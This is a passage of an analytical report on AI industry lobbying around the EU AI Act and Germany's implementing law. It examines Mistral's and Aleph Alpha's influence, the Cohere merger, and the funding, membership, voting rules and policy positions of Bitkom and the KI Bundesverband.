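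Over the summer, some 150 European companies signed an open letter warning of disproportionate costs and liability. One of its three initiators was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who now advises Mistral, a Paris AI developer founded that spring. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss AI. Afterwards, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI.

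Spain, which held the Council presidency, was working on a tiered compromise that would place heavier duties on the most powerful models. The three governments rejected it in November, and the talks stalled. The governments wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves, with binding rules only for applications. According to Fortune (2023), the law would then have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. On 17 November the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, also came out against two-tier rules, Table.Media reported. The member states planned another attempt for 23 November, according to Agence Europe. A week after that, the German data protection authorities publicly sided with Parliament and called for regulation of the models themselves, Table.Media reported.

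In the lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. On Mistral's behalf, O argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Both companies warned that Europe would fall behind the United States and China and lose its chance at a "sovereign" AI industry.

The argument about applications has some merit, because the harm a model does depends largely on its use, and a developer can't assess every use in advance. Compliance also costs a small company proportionately more than it costs Google. But some defects, such as bias learned from data, arise in training. A hospital or employer that buys a biased model can neither inspect the training data nor retrain the model, so a rule that applies only to buyers, many of which are also European companies, puts the duty on those least able to meet it.

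The argument about costs is weaker against the Spanish compromise than against Parliament's text, because the compromise's tiers would have spared small developers the heaviest duties. Aleph Alpha and Mistral may have expected to grow into the upper tier, or feared that any rule for models would expand later, but their public case was mostly about the burden on companies of their size at the time.

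### What the final Act contained

In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, the negotiators reached a deal that was closer to the Spanish compromise than to self-regulation. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

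Corporate Europe Observatory regards the result as a major victory for the industry. The negotiators removed most of Parliament's binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, and according to the group, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024. That number grows as developers train larger models, because the threshold is fixed. In a joint press release with LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) went further and described general-purpose AI as "largely exempted" from the rules. That is too strong, because the law sets binding duties for every provider, though it is fair to call the duties below the threshold light.

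### Meetings and influence

Corporate Europe Observatory holds that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with the large technology companies, "captured" the making of the law, and that the two start-ups made the decisive difference. The documented evidence is substantial. It consists of the 12 meetings, the invitation to Meseberg, the lobby papers, and a German position that matched those papers on the central point. It is reasonable to infer that Aleph Alpha had some influence. The German government met the company repeatedly on a technical subject and then adopted its distinction between models and applications, so it probably learned something from the company.

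It is unclear how much Aleph Alpha influenced the government, which also heard the same demand from the industry federation BDI, 150 companies and France. Google and Microsoft had been making it for longer, and the KI Bundesverband had a position of its own. There is no count of how often ministers met critics of the industry in those months, so it is also unclear how unusual Aleph Alpha's access was. In Brussels, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. The start-ups did not get self-regulation, which suggests that they did not capture the process, but they may have asked for no rules in order to end up with few.

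The French evidence is stronger because it is first-hand. Stanislas Polu, the founder of the AI company Dust, attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards that he had been able to say something one week and see Macron make an announcement based on it the next, though he may overrate his own importance.

The one confirmed revolving-door case in the dispute is also French. As secretary of state in 2022, O had called for more regulation. A year later he was running Mistral's EU relations, according to Social Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and that several senators criticised his role. The report doesn't establish that he broke the restrictions.

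Another suspicion concerns Microsoft, which announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of 15 million euros in February 2024. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been in preparation during the negotiations. According to people involved, the large American companies had lobbied less in that period because Mistral was doing it for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. The motives remain in question, since the two companies' common interest would explain the same behaviour without any arrangement.

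Neither start-up seems to have answered the charge of capture directly, but both commented on the law. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable". Andrulis called it "fine" and said that "a lot of work", without specifying whose, had led to significant improvements "on the finish line".

### The agreement with Cohere

Aleph Alpha had asked for lighter rules so that Europe could have its own developers of foundation models. On 5 September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, it shifted from training such models to software that helps companies and authorities use AI, according to Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*, an entry in a directory of European software. The directory also lists a merger with the Canadian AI company Cohere, dated 24 April 2026. It puts the combined value at 20 billion dollars and describes the deal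 as awaiting regulatory approval.

The AI Act does not explain the change of course. Its duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, and Andrulis had been content with them. A defender of Aleph Alpha could say that the merger confirms the company's old warning, because a European developer turned out to be too small to survive alone. But in that case the problem was probably the cost of computing power and the size of its rivals, and an exemption from the Act would have changed neither.

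The merger with Cohere seriously weakens Aleph Alpha's claim to special consideration if sovereignty means that Europeans own and control the company that makes the model. Much of the claim survives if sovereignty means that a German authority can keep its data and software out of reach of American providers, because Aleph Alpha's software runs on the Schwarz group's German cloud or on the customer's own machines, and Cohere is Canadian. Customers would still depend on decisions that managers in Canada might make about the models.

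Aleph Alpha's wording fits this narrower meaning. In July 2026, three months after the agreement, it told the register that it wanted to protect the interests of AI providers "with a German location" ("mit Deutschem Standort"). Both Google and a Canadian-owned company with an office in Heidelberg would qualify. Mistral registered its own project on the German implementing law in August. In its description, published in Lobbyregister's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026), Mistral asks for little bureaucracy and room for innovation and doesn't mention sovereignty.

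## Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband

Bitkom declared spending 5.15 to 5.16 million euros on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government in 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Bitkom e.V* (2026). That is about three times what Microsoft declared and almost 90% of the combined total for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### What an association adds

Joining an association gives a company another way to reach the government. An association can claim to speak for a whole industry, and a demand looks less self-serving when hundreds of companies share it. German ministries also routinely ask national associations to comment on draft laws. For example, the finance ministry published its draft of the annual tax act on 19 May 2026, and Bitkom sent the ministry five pages of comments on 12 June. A start-up that pays the membership fee can contribute to such comments even if it has no lobbyist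 of its own.

Bitkom reports the cost of this work in its own register entry, so Microsoft's declared 1.66 million euros leaves out most of what Bitkom spends on positions that Microsoft helped to write. At most, the figure includes the fee Microsoft pays Bitkom. If it does, adding the two entries counts that fee twice.

Under its statutes (*Satzung*, 2024), Bitkom passes the cost of its membership in the industry federation BDI on to its ordinary members. A German software company may therefore pay for its own lobbyists, Bitkom's and the BDI's, and all three may write to the same ministry about the same law.

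### Bitkom's money and people

Bitkom had 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024, according to its *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025). Its income that year was 18.32 million euros, of which 15.6 million came from membership fees. In 2025 it collected slightly more in fees and reported no donations and no public grants above 10,000 euros. Bitkom spends about a third as much on federal lobbying as it collects in fees.

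Bitkom had declared 4.56 to 4.57 million euros for 2022, so its lobbying spending rose by about 13 percent in three years. This increase is too small to support the idea that Google and Microsoft moved their lobbying into the association, although their own declared spending fell sharply over roughly the same period. Google's alone fell by 1.7 million euros, while Bitkom's rose by only 0.6 million, much of which could be higher salaries.

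Bitkom now lists 222 regulatory projects and names 256 lobbyists, who account for 24.32 full-time equivalents. In May 2024 it named only 48, according to Lobbyregister (2024). The lobbyists outnumber Bitkom's whole staff, which was 106 in the transparency report, because many of them are employees of member companies. Two of these, Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Larissa Mikolaschek of the company Sest, are also on the board of Bitkom's AI working group.

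The list is a poor guide to which companies are influential in Bitkom. It omits Agnes Heftberger and Rebekka Weiß, two Microsoft managers who sit on Bitkom bodies. In June 2026, it still included Jonas Andrulis, the co-founder of Aleph Alpha, a year after he had left Bitkom's presidium.

Six of the 256 report a public role. Four were interns, one with a member of the Bundestag and three in ministries. The fifth, Carlo Zensus, was a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag until March 2025. The sixth reports a role at the economics ministry, with no end date listed, that seems to involve preparing meetings of an expert group. None reports a senior office, so this is little evidence that Bitkom is a destination for former officials.

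### The companies inside Bitkom

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI list Bitkom among their memberships, and Aleph Alpha is also active in it. Microsoft has the strongest position, as Heftberger, who runs its German subsidiary, was the only person from these six companies on the 16-member presidium presented in June 2025 (Bitkom, 2025). Andrulis was no longer on the presidium, but Schwarz, Bosch and SAP, whose groups had all invested in Aleph Alpha, each had a seat.

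Microsoft and Aleph Alpha also each hold one of the eight seats on the board of the AI working group, according to Bitkom's *Artificial Intelligence*. The other six belong to SAP, BMW, Bosch, Sest, the car parts supplier ZF and the translation company DeepL. Google is among the group's active members.

Bitkom's *Intellectual Property*, the page of a working group, names all four large American companies. The group's work includes copyright, which is Google's main concern about AI models in Germany. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft are active in the cloud policy group, according to Bitkom's *Cloud Politik Gaia X*. Amazon's cloud division therefore takes part in German policy work through Bitkom, although it is missing from the company's own register entry.

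### Whether large American companies steer it

Microsoft openly helps to write the papers of associations it belongs to, which gives reason to suspect that the large American companies steer Bitkom. Bitkom says that no single company can, because it has so many members and spreads its fees widely, and that it represents the common interests of the industry rather than those of individual companies. Of its members, 82.7 percent have their headquarters in Germany and 6.3 percent, or about 144 companies, in the United States. Each ordinary member has one vote, whatever its size or fee.

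The voting rule offers real protection, but about a third of the companies that Bitkom counts as members have no vote on who runs it. These are the more than 700 start-ups that have joined for 100 euros a year. Bitkom's *Germany's Digital Association* limits this rate to companies that are less than six years old, have at most 50 employees and earn less than 10 million euros, among other conditions. Under the statutes, these start-ups are associate members, and only ordinary members vote in the general meeting, which elects the main board and sets the fees. The start-ups may still nominate candidates for the main board and sit on it.

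A corporate group can also have several votes, because each membership covers a single legal entity. Bitkom gives a discount to groups that enrol more than one. Amazon Deutschland Services and Amazon Web Services both appear in working groups, as do Deutsche Telekom and its subsidiary T-Systems. Any ordinary member may cast proxy votes for up to three others. These rules do not give 144 American companies a majority, and German groups can use them too.

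Fees are less evenly spread among members than votes. The 100 largest payers supply just under half of the fees, an average of about 78,000 euros each. Fees depend on revenue and headcount. Under Bitkom's *Membership Fee Regulations* (2022), each relevant employee added 346,000 euros to the sum on which Bitkom calculated the fee. If one average large payer left, Bitkom would lose about half a percent of its fee income, so it would have little reason to fear a single threat to resign, but good reason to fear a joint threat from twenty or thirty of the largest payers. Bitkom breaks fees down by company size, not country, so the American share could be well above 6.3 percent.

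Large companies probably gain most from the working groups. Bitkom has more than 100 of them, and every member may send people, but only companies with policy staff can do so regularly. Five of the 20 active companies that Bitkom features from its AI group are American: Cisco, Dell, Google, IBM and Nvidia. That is four times the American share of the membership. The lists for cloud policy and intellectual property contain even more American names. Bitkom chose which companies to feature and may have preferred famous ones, so these proportions are only weak evidence of who takes part.

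Bitkom's positions are a better test, because a captured association would rarely contradict the companies that captured it. Google objects to the mention of digital sovereignty in the draft procurement law, whereas strengthening digital sovereignty is one of the main aims in Bitkom's statutes. Microsoft would leave the GDPR largely unchanged, but Bitkom wants noticeably lighter documentation and reporting duties under it and sent three ministries 65 pages on the subject in May 2026. Bitkom also wants higher turnover thresholds for merger control, which would spare companies some reviews, but it warns against gaps in protection "in digital markets" in particular, and a large American company that buys up smaller rivals is unlikely to have asked for that warning.

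Large companies very likely have more influence on Bitkom than their votes alone would give them, and this applies to Telekom, SAP and Bosch as much as to Microsoft. A suspicion directed only at the American ones is therefore too narrow, and there is no good evidence that they control Bitkom.

### The KI Bundesverband and its academy

The KI Bundesverband was closed to large companies until 2026, when it changed its statutes to create a membership class for companies with an AI department of at least ten full-time employees. The first 15 to join included the coffee retailer Tchibo, the engine maker Deutz and the IT company Cancom, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). None of the large American companies was among them. Several of the new members mainly use AI and don't sell it, so the association now has to represent buyers as well as the start-ups that want to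 sell to them.

The KI Bundesverband's lobbying is harder to trace than Bitkom's because the association shares the work with its subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz. An older entry for the association brings the number of registrations to three. Bitkom has a commercial subsidiary for conferences and training and a charitable one that organises a yearly "digital day", but it declares that it does its lobbying itself.

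| Registrant | Number | First registered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KI Bundesverband e.V. | R002203 | 28 February 2022 | ended 26 February 2024 |
| Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz | R005990 | 24 May 2023 | current in June 2026 |
| Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V. | R006319 | 25 October 2023 | current in June 2026 |

The dates come from the Lobbyregister entries *KI Bundesverband e.V* (2023), *Akademie für künstliche lntelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026) and *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2026). All three list the same telephone number and the same room in a Berlin building. The association's e-mail address for political matters was in its old entry and is now in the academy's, which fits the division of labour. The two current entries were updated within nine minutes of each other on 29 June 2026.

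Adding up the association's and the academy's entries can count the same money twice. For example, the association might pay the academy 100,000 euros to lobby for it. If the association declares the payment and the academy declares the salaries it covers, the entries add up to 200,000 euros, although only 100,000 went into lobbying. A sound total adds both entries for the same financial year and subtracts any payments between the two organisations. Staff can also be counted twice, because one person can appear in both lists. All three registrations existed at the same time for the four months from October 2023 to February 2024, which included the final negotiations on the AI Act.

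The academy is also a charitable company, a status that German law reserves for organisations serving the public. Training people to use AI fits that purpose easily, but lobbying for an industry fits it less well unless the academy's positions go beyond what the association's members want for themselves. The overlap in address and staff contacts makes the two roles hard to tell apart from outside, though it doesn't show that anything is improper.

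### The AI Act and the German implementing law

Bitkom wants the German government to name the supervisory authorities for the AI Act quickly and to pass an implementing law that is clear, practical and friendly to innovation. It also wants Germany to apply the Act much as other EU countries do. It sent a 12-page paper on this to the Chancellery and three ministries on 24 March 2024, nearly two years before the cabinet adopted its draft of the law.

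Aleph Alpha's project on the same law has the same German title as Bitkom's and makes similar demands. One probably copied the other, or both took the title from a common draft. This isn't surprising, since Aleph Alpha is on the board of the AI working group. An official who finds both entries should therefore not treat them as independent opinions.

Bitkom asks that the options for intervening in the market ("Möglichkeiten für Markteingriffe") not be exploited. This may mean only that Germany should not add powers beyond those in the Act, which any company selling in several countries would want. It could also mean that the authority should hold back from using the powers it has, such as taking a dangerous product off the market, and that would weaken the law considerably.

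Bitkom also asks that the law not duplicate or contradict sector-specific rules. This concerns high-risk systems, because the AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in certain products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices. Manufacturers like Bosch would probably gain more from this request than Google or Microsoft.

The KI Bundesverband's interests are clearest on public purchasing. It supports the "Deutschland-Stack", a planned national technology platform for the state, and wants it to include domestic AI models, according to Lobbyregister's *Aufbau eines Deutschland-Stacks* (2025). This would give start-ups a large customer that American suppliers would risk losing. Bitkom also favours digital sovereignty, but a preference for domestic products would divide its members, because its cloud policy group includes Amazon Web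 Services, Google and Microsoft and their European competitors Ionos and OVH. The KI Bundesverband also faces a difficulty, because it is less obvious which models count as domestic since Aleph Alpha stopped focusing on training foundation models and agreed to merge with Cohere.

Both associations have members with conflicting interests on general-purpose models. The AI Act requires model developers to inform the companies that build on their models, which burdens Google, OpenAI or a start-up that trains its own. A start-up that builds recruitment software on somebody else's model needs this information, because it may have to meet the high-risk duties itself. Its interest here is the same as that of Bosch or Tchibo, and opposed to that of a model developer its own size. Aleph Alpha took the developers' side in 2023.

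Postponing the high-risk duties, as the Digital Omnibus proposed, divides companies differently. A ten-person company without a lawyer gains more from an extra year than Microsoft does. But a start-up that has already paid for its compliance work loses the advantage that work gave it, and cautious customers may put off buying until they know the final rules. Bitkom doesn't ask for a delay in the description of its project on the implementing law. Its request to name the authorities quickly is compatible with a delay, since companies want to know who will supervise them before the duties begin, whether or not the duties are postponed.
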